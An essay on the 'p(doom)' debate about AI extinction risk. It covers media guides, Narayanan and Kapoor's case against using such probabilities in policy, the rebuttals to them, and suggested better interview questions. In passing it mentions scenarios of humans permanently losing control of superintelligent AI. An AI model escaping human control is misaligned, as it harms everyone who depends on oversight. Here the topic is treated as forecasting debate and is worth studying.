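Within a day of Coxon's post, Axios published a guide for people who had never heard the term, Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). It includes warnings that readers of the 2023 headlines seldom got. The guide calls p(doom) shorthand for a best guess, and explains that some people mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. It says there is no scientific way to work out the odds, and quotes Hinton's range alongside his remark to CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

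The guide could still mislead a newcomer. It opens with researchers admitting to a "non-zero chance" of human extinction within a decade, which greatly understates Hubinger's estimate. One of its headings is "What are the odds of p(doom)?", as though p(doom) were the catastrophe and not its probability. A chart higher up gives experts' estimates of "catastrophic harm" from AI between 2025 and 2030, including 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. These look like p(doom)s, but they come from a survey about separate harms, and a 12.8% chance of extinction from misinformation by 2030 would be implausible.

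The Los Angeles Times didn't use the term p(doom) in its guide. It asked in the headline whether there was really a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone, then described how a disaster might happen and why optimists expect people to prevent one. The guide would give readers a better idea of what the two sides believe, but the only estimate it included was Hubinger's.

On PBS News Hour, presenter Geoff Bennett suggested that people who give these figures are describing a theoretical chain of events involving a far more capable system, not a chatbot that wants to kill everyone. Ramkumar agreed and explained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help. He added that researchers weren't necessarily calling the outcome likely. That is a fair reading of a 10% estimate, but ordinary safety standards would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as an enormous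 risk.

An Axios reporter wrote that 10% can be shorthand inside a laboratory for great uncertainty about a new technology, but that hardly anyone would accept such a risk when boarding a flight or taking a medicine. The reporter compared the warning to a Boeing safety chief telling passengers before take-off that the company's future aircraft have a 10% chance of ending in disaster. Boeing could base its figure on tests and decades of crashes, which Hubinger can't. But passengers would want to know why the company was still building the planes even if the figure were poorly founded.

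Paul Christiano, whose 50% estimate had made headlines in May 2023, joined OpenAI's board in the week of the alarm. The statement from him that Axios quoted included a condition but no percentage. He wrote that if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

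## Is the question worth asking?

Two computer scientists at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think governments should ignore p(doom)s. They made their case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) and reissued the essay in 2026, when they thought these numbers were influencing politics more than ever. In a new preface, they accept that people who give the numbers don't mean to mislead. They have nothing against forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a panel of AI experts whose forecasts the Forecasting Research Institute collects. They object that a p(doom), unlike nearly every other percentage politicians see, doesn't come from a "validated model or method".

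They write that if the two of them predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for evidence. They want people to ask for evidence about AI too, and they consider what a forecaster could offer in reply: past cases, a theory, or a good record of judgement.

### Insurers, asteroids and hunches

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which is close enough for setting a premium. People have suggested estimating the risk from AI by comparison with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps with the main unknowns, which are whether people can build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it.

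A theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger, rarer ones. Data from nuclear tests help physicists estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and other physicists investigated in 1942 whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it, and the first bomb test went ahead three years later. Nobody has comparable equations for what a superintelligent machine would do or how governments would respond to one.

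That leaves judgement, which differs enormously from person to person. In the X-Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might engage in, such as an AI accidentally killing everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

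Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an excellent record on other questions is a reason to trust someone's forecast of AI catastrophe, partly because the usual scoring rules barely penalize people for exaggerating tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They estimate it would take about a trillion forecasts to show from Brier scores that this forecaster was worse.

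That enormous number depends on the two forecasters answering different questions, most of them about everyday events, so that luck hides the small difference in skill. A test on rare events alone would be much quicker. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. If 1% had been right, the chance of that would be only

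0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so the forecaster would already look too gloomy. Catching somebody who says 0.01% would take about 30,000 events. The bigger obstacle is that a person who judges floods and bankruptcies well may have no special skill at judging superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so anyone who is unsure has a reason to choose the higher end of their range. But an estimate near the higher end isn't necessarily inflated. If a person thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, their estimate should be the average, 5.05%, which is about fifty times the lower figure.

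Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest when applied to government. A state that stops companies from releasing their AI models openly has to justify the restriction to the people it burdens, whereas someone who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby owes nobody an explanation. In their view, experts turn vague fears into numbers, which politicians then turn back into vague feelings. Lina Khan, for example, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, about a thousand times higher than Narayanan and Kapoor would accept from anyone using that label.

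### What "negligible" leaves out

Liron Shapira devoted an episode of his podcast, Doom Debates, to the essay within days. In the notes to the episode, *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), he accuses the two men of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. This misses their point, which is that nobody has enough evidence about AI to justify a particular number to the public. They accept that one-off events can have probabilities, and even recommend *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, in which Scott Alexander defends giving a number to questions like whether people will land on Mars before 2050.

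A better reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, came from a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus. It points out that Narayanan and Kapoor have estimates of their own. They recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and they think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Both opinions depend on some idea of how large the risk is, but "negligible" could mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a billion to another. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that predictions vary widely "because we are clueless", according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Yet she suspects that the superforecasters are nearer the truth than the people who give high numbers, which is a rough estimate too.

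Decisions can also imply a probability that nobody has stated. Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing £1 trillion. If the chance is *p*, the precaution saves 0.5 × *p* × £1,000 billion on average, which exceeds its cost when *p* is above 0.2%. A minister who rejects it purely on cost is acting as though the risk were lower than that, and voters may want to know why. A minister might also reject it for other reasons, such as doubting that it would work.

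Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that make sense whether the risk is high or low. That works for precautions that require little sacrifice, but some options conflict. A government can't both halt the development of advanced AI and leave companies free to develop it as fast as they can. Aryeh Englander, the graduate student who studies such estimates, wrote under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would raise it, either.

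Others argue that the threshold for acting is too low for an exact figure to be needed. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* sets it at a 1% chance that people will develop a technology within a decade that humanity might not survive. By that standard, precautions are warranted whether the risk is 10% or 30%, though the difference still matters for deciding how much to spend on them. Narayanan and Kapoor would still ask how the 1% was estimated. A 1% risk to billions of lives could justify halting AI development altogether, which they think would be incredibly unwise on so little evidence.

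Numbers also let people check whether their opinions fit together, as the Metaculus manager's own example shows by accident. It features someone who gives a one-in-a-million chance to an AI catastrophe and 1% to an AI-assisted cyberattack that cuts off America's electricity for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise the chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand. But an attack followed by a catastrophe must already have had a probability of

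0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000, which is ten times the chance the person gave to a catastrophe of any kind. At least one of the three estimates has to change. If the person had only said "very unlikely, but I'd worry more after a big cyberattack", nobody could have spotted the contradiction.

The manager also values numbers for tracking change. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% on 15 December and 45% on 28 January, the day President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". It jumped to 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on the 24th. The estimate would have shown a reader the growing danger more clearly than politicians' wording. Readers could see from a rising p(doom) that people are becoming more worried, but they will never be able to check that worry against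 an event like the invasion.

### Saying "Zimbabwe"

The LessWrong critic who used the jar of beans makes a different objection, that a p(doom) treats people as spectators of their own future. He asks readers for the probability that they will say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute. An observer could sensibly estimate it, but the readers can just decide whether to say it.

Announcing a number can also change the outcome. If a man tells his wife that he sees an 8% chance of divorce within five years, she may conclude that he isn't committed and answer with 14%, which makes him more pessimistic. The critic sees the same danger when the leader of a company or country predicts that rivals won't slow down, because the rivals are likely to take this as a sign that the leader doesn't plan to slow down either.

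Low numbers can cause trouble too. Suppose a researcher thinks the risk is 40% without strict regulation and 1% with it, and is 95% sure that governments will regulate. Her p(doom) is

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.95%.

A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* noted that some optimistic forecasts probably assume that governments will restrict the technology. If a forecaster puts the risk at about 3% with regulation and 40% without it, a legislator who hears only "about 3%" and decides that regulation is unnecessary would be accepting the 40% risk.

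Commenters replied to the critic that people can assign a probability to something they influence. One gave the example of his own chance of saying "Zimbabwe", which he put near zero because he was typing alone and had no reason to speak. He estimated that p(doom) would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between the best and worst choices open to him. Another commenter had often refused to exchange p(doom)s, for the same reason as the critic. When someone asked him whether he really believed he could shift the odds by more than a couple of percent, he had to admit it was a good question.

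This reply works for most people, because they can give a p(doom) without first deciding how to spend their lives. Their choices can still matter, since with eight billion people alive, lowering the probability by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives in expectation. The reply is less convincing for the head of a leading AI company, whose decisions might change the probability by whole percentage points. When Dario Amodei gives 25%, he is partly predicting what he and a few people he knows will do. The critic adds that ordinary people, like voters, decide alongside many others who think the same way, so their choices can matter together even when no single one does.

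A conditional question avoids much of this difficulty. In the thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reprints, Yudkowsky first objects that people should ask for the chance of doom given a particular action. He would rather ask for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that would prevent extinction. If one person answers that no policy is needed and another wants a worldwide ban backed by military force, they learn more about each other than they would from hearing 5% and 60%.

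Commenters also found Yudkowsky's question hard to answer. One wondered whether the policy was for the United Nations, American regulators or the top staff of the laboratories. Another pointed out that any policy leaves some risk, and didn't know whether he wanted that risk cut to 50%, 10% or 1%. Explaining what "prevent" means therefore still requires a probability.

Christiano doubted that making no effort at all was a coherent idea, and a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave a reason. People can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact without considering human action, but there would be no AI without human action. It is also hard to separate safety work from ordinary business, because a company that wants customers has to make its systems follow instructions. A useful conditional question has to name a specific measure, such as a treaty, rather than "doing nothing".

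### Gloomer's good news

The critic would also rather ask what changed someone's mind than ask for their conclusion. He invents a naturally sad man called Gloomer who, for no particular reason, starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime. Gloomer then learns of a promising alignment technique that would solve part of the problem, and his odds fall to 9 to 1. If someone asks for his p(doom), he gives the terrible-sounding answer of 90%, but he tells them about the technique if they ask what changed his mind.

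In Bayesian terms, Gloomer's evidence divided his odds by 11. Someone who doesn't share his temperament can still use that evidence. If she started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and agreed about how strong the evidence was, she would move to odds of 1 to 99, or 1%. Averaging her 10% with Gloomer's 90% would have moved her in the wrong direction, to 50%.

Gloomer's 11 is no better founded than a p(doom), and he could have made it up. But he has also named a technique, which experts can examine and dispute. The listener needs to check whether she had already allowed for the same research, so that she doesn't count it twice.

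*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a forum post from August 2026, explains why its author's estimate rose from 3.38% in 2025 to 17.42%. The 2025 figure differs from the 2.76% he published in June of that year, which he had calculated after a live debate. From 3.38% to 17.42%, the odds rose about sixfold, from roughly 0.035 to 0.211. Someone who thinks both of those percentages are far too high could still learn something from his reasons for the rise.

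Yudkowsky also objects to the number's effect on people's thinking. He doesn't force his own rough sense of the risk into a probability because he thinks that might distort it. Most people have had no training in giving probabilities, yet others demand one from them. He warns that people with the same number may have wildly different ideas of how AI will develop. One commenter compared this to two people who each tell the other the average of a set of numbers. If both say "seven", they will probably think they agree, though one set could be 6 and 8 and the other 1 and 13.

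Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about science and technology, had a similar worry about essays. He wrote *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* as an imaginary interview because, after struggling with a conventional essay, he decided that such forms imply "more confidence than warranted" on this subject. A bare percentage leaves out even more of a person's doubts than an essay does.

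### "I'm an under 10% guy"

King also objects, in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, that the term has become a sign of membership among people who worry about AI and an easy target for everyone else. He thinks explicit probabilities sound strange to most people, who may reject both the wording and the claim when the claim is strange too. Campaigners alarmed the public about nuclear war, asteroids and climate change without arguing over Bayesian probability. He suggests getting people used to probabilities on harmless subjects first, such as a 60% chance of going to a party tonight.

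A commenter answered that believing AI might well kill everyone sets a person apart far more than any phrase does, and is much easier to mock. King replied that people react more to familiar labels than to ideas, as when someone rejects the name "effective altruist" but still looks for effective charities.

The reaction to Coxon's post in September 2026 offers some support for King. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* didn't dismiss the danger, and it criticised people who did so by reflex. But it also made fun of researchers who sort themselves by their numbers ("I'm an under 10% guy") and compared the habit to late-night talk in a student dormitory. The percentages put off a writer who was willing to listen to the warning. Other readers may have taken the danger seriously only because of the percentages, and nobody has measured which reaction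 was more common.

### One useful bit

Shapira concedes a good deal to the critics. If everyone put the risk between 10% and 90%, he would call p(doom) a dumb meme too, and wouldn't spend a debate on whether 30% or 70% was better. But by his account, more than a third of his guests either dispute the idea of giving such a probability or give one he considers absurd, such as 0.1%. He therefore thinks the answer carries about one bit of information, the amount in a reply to a yes-or-no question when both replies are equally likely. If a third of guests fall outside his range, the exact figure is

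−(1/3) log₂(1/3) − (2/3) log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.92 bits.

He considers this important because it tells him where to begin. His example is the debate between Max Tegmark (more than 90%) and Dean Ball (less than 0.1%). He found their policy argument much clearer once they had given their numbers, and thought the gap explained most of their disagreement.

The men's views on policy could also have shaped their estimates, since a person who dislikes regulation has a reason to believe that the danger is small. Shapira could have tested this by asking each man to suppose that the other's number was right. If Ball would support much stricter rules at a 90% risk, his estimate matters to his position, and if not, he and Tegmark disagree about something else, such as whether regulation works.

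*In partial defence of p(doom)* describes a similar use. When its author meets people who build AI at a leading company, he assumes that anyone who says less than 1% probably hasn't heard the main arguments and needs to hear them. With someone who says 80%, he can go straight to what people in that job should do. He sees little point in people who already know the subject asking each other the question, and admits that the meme makes them copy one another. Treating a low answer as a sign of ignorance is risky, though, because superforecasters who had spent months on the arguments still gave well under 1%.

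In a conversation with the critic, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, gave a different defense of the question, arguing that p(doom) is catchy enough to get people thinking about a risk they would otherwise ignore. He asked whether election betting markets were bad too. The critic replied that other things have also drawn attention to AI, such as METR's chart of how long a task AI systems can complete, so dropping p(doom) wouldn't end discussion of it. He approves of election markets because what they measure is clearly specified.

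The alarm of September 2026 only partly supports Mowshowitz. Coxon's frightening sentence spread without a percentage, but Hubinger's "more than 10%" then gave journalists a figure to explain and compare, and may have prolonged the coverage.

### Gowers starts reading

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), one of Kruel's interviewees, describes approaching the subject as an outsider. He had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He had put off finding out, partly because he feared what he might conclude. He wondered how, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without trying to prevent it.

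Gowers sorts the arguments into layers. The first is what occurs to people when they start thinking about the subject, the second is the standard replies, the third is the replies to those, and so on. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never published. In it he mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now thinks his arguments were mostly first-layer ones, which people who know the subject had answered long before.

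If a host had asked Gowers for his p(doom) that January, listeners would have heard a number from one of the world's leading mathematicians without learning that he hadn't yet read the replies to his own argument. A host who asked why he thought so would have found that out within a minute. Gowers doesn't try to persuade readers of any particular position, because he is "far too uncertain". He wants people who dismiss the risk for a first-layer reason to learn the answers to it.

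A 2023 talk about estimating the risk, published as *Will AI end everything?*, had a similar effect on its audience. The speaker gave a number, but listeners most often said the talk had helped them feel able to think about the question for themselves instead of deferring to others. Because the speaker built the estimate step by step, listeners could disagree with individual steps.

Gowers also mentions a calculation that doesn't require a p(doom). If mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That number is the same whether the chance falls from 50% to 49.9% or from 2% to 1.9%. People deciding what to work on mostly need to know how much they can change the risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure.

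### Better ways to ask

Most of the faults have a fairly simple remedy.

| Fault | Remedy | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| People have different events in mind | Name the event and the period | "How likely is it that AI will kill everyone by 2050?" |
| One number hides what people could do about the risk | Ask for conditional probabilities | "And if governments agreed a ten-year pause? If they didn't?" |
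| Earlier answers influence later ones | Collect answers before showing anyone else's | "Please write down your estimate before we start." |
| People without an estimate make one up | Accept "I don't know" | "Do you have an estimate, or is it too uncertain to say?" |
| The number takes the place of the argument | Ask for reasons first | "How do you expect this to go, and why?" |

Two of these remedies conflict. Asking for reasons first may shift the guest's estimate, but asking for the number first may lead the guest to spend the interview defending it. Hosts can solve this by having guests privately write down an estimate, or that they have none, then discussing the reasons and asking again at the end. If the answer changes, the host can ask which part of the conversation changed it.

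Conditions can get lost when other people repeat an answer. One commenter on Yudkowsky's thread disliked asking for the risk "using present techniques", because people will build superintelligence with whatever techniques exist by then, and others will quote the answer as a plain forecast. An answer is harder to misreport when the event, the deadline and the condition are in the same sentence as the number, rather than only in the question. An example is "If there's no treaty, I'd put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 20%."

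If a host accepts "I don't know", the head of an AI company can easily avoid an awkward subject. The host can follow up by asking for a range and letting the guest choose both ends. A guest who can't give a range may still be able to say whether a treaty would halve the risk or barely affect it.

All this takes longer than asking "What's your p(doom)?", and not every host has the time. Someone replying to Yudkowsky's thread suggested telling people to keep their number to themselves and asking what would change it. That is nearly as short, and even a guest who has never thought of a number can answer it.
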